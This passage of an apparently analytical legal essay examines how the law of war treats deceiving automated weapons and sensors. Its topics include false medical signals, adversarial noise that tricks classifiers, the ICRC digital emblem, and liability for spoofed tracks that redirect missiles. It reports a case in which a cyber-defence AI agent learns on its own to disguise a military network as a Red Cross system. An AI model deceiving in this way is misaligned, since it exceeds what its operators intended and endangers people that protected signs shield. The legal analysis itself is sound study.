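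The functional reading fits the purpose of the rule well. If armies could lawfully fake medical signals to deceive machines, the army whose software respected those signals most reliably would be the easiest to ambush. That army would then have a reason to make its software ignore them, which would endanger real ambulances. The narrow reading stays closer to the treaty's words, which could matter at a criminal trial. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. A judge might accept that a state had broken the treaty but hesitate to convict a commander on the functional reading.

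The two readings will often lead to the same result. If the port officer sees "medical aircraft" on the screen and holds fire, the signal has deceived a person through a machine, and even the narrow reading probably applies. The readings differ most clearly when a weapon holds fire automatically.

The functional reading is harder to apply when the signal would mean nothing to a person. For example, an adversary might transmit what sounds like random noise but causes a classifier to detect a medical convoy. White, Kwik and Velenczei consider this analogous to displaying a false emblem if the adversary designed the noise for that purpose, but they concede that the line between perfidy and ordinary electronic warfare may be hard to draw. Investigators would also need to show that the designer wanted the label "medical", not just any label that would stop the battery from firing.

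In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue that the ban on misusing protected emblems, such as the red cross, applies whether or not the misuse deceives anyone and whether or not the operators foresaw it. They describe a cyber-defence agent that learns that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone and disguises a military network as one. It is still debated whether an internet address or other technical data can count as a protected sign.

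The International Committee of the Red Cross has developed a digital emblem backed by cryptographic certificates, which participants tested at a NATO cyber centre's exercise. The emblem should make a protected identity much harder to forge. But an authentic emblem could still mislead, for instance if somebody used a real hospital's certificate to hide a missile store.

### Responsibility for a redirected attack

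If the aircraft near the port had been an airliner, the adversary would have used someone else's missile to kill civilians. The law of war has no special rule for this, and there appears to be no court decision on it, so the legal answer depends on more general duties.

An adversary that sends a false track to make the battery hit an airliner is probably as responsible as if it had fired the missile itself, because it chose a civilian target and used the battery as the weapon. This does not automatically excuse the battery's owner, because anyone who decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. The law judges the officer on the information reasonably available at the time, so an officer who followed sound procedures may have done nothing unlawful. A commander who knew the radar was easy to deceive and still allowed a launch on radar evidence alone would be harder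 to defend.

Responsibility is less clear when the countermeasure is defensive. Suppose a defender broadcasts false positions to protect an oil port, and an attacking drone crashes into a block of flats. The defender did not choose the flats, much as an air-defence crew does not choose where wreckage lands. But armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, so it matters what the defender could foresee. Diverting drones over open water is easier to justify than sending them towards a city. The state that launched the drone also has duties, particularly if it knew about the interference and chose a route near people outside the war. Ukraine's apology to Finland for its stray drones is compatible with its blaming Russian electronic warfare.

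Individual guilt is harder to establish than a state's responsibility, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly believed the airliner was a missile did not intend to kill civilians, and an engineer who overlooked a weakness in the software probably did not either. The state might owe compensation even if nobody on the defending side committed a crime. Naming one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would show investigators whom to question, but it could also put the blame on an officer for a fault the officer could not have seen.

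Proving what the adversary intended may be harder still. White, Kwik and Velenczei note that a state could claim it did not foresee its system learning a deception, and that testing this claim would probably require forensic access to the system. The records in the Senate committee's bill would help with the defender's side of the case only if they included the raw radar signal, because a log that began with the track would make it look as if an officer had correctly approved an attack on a missile.
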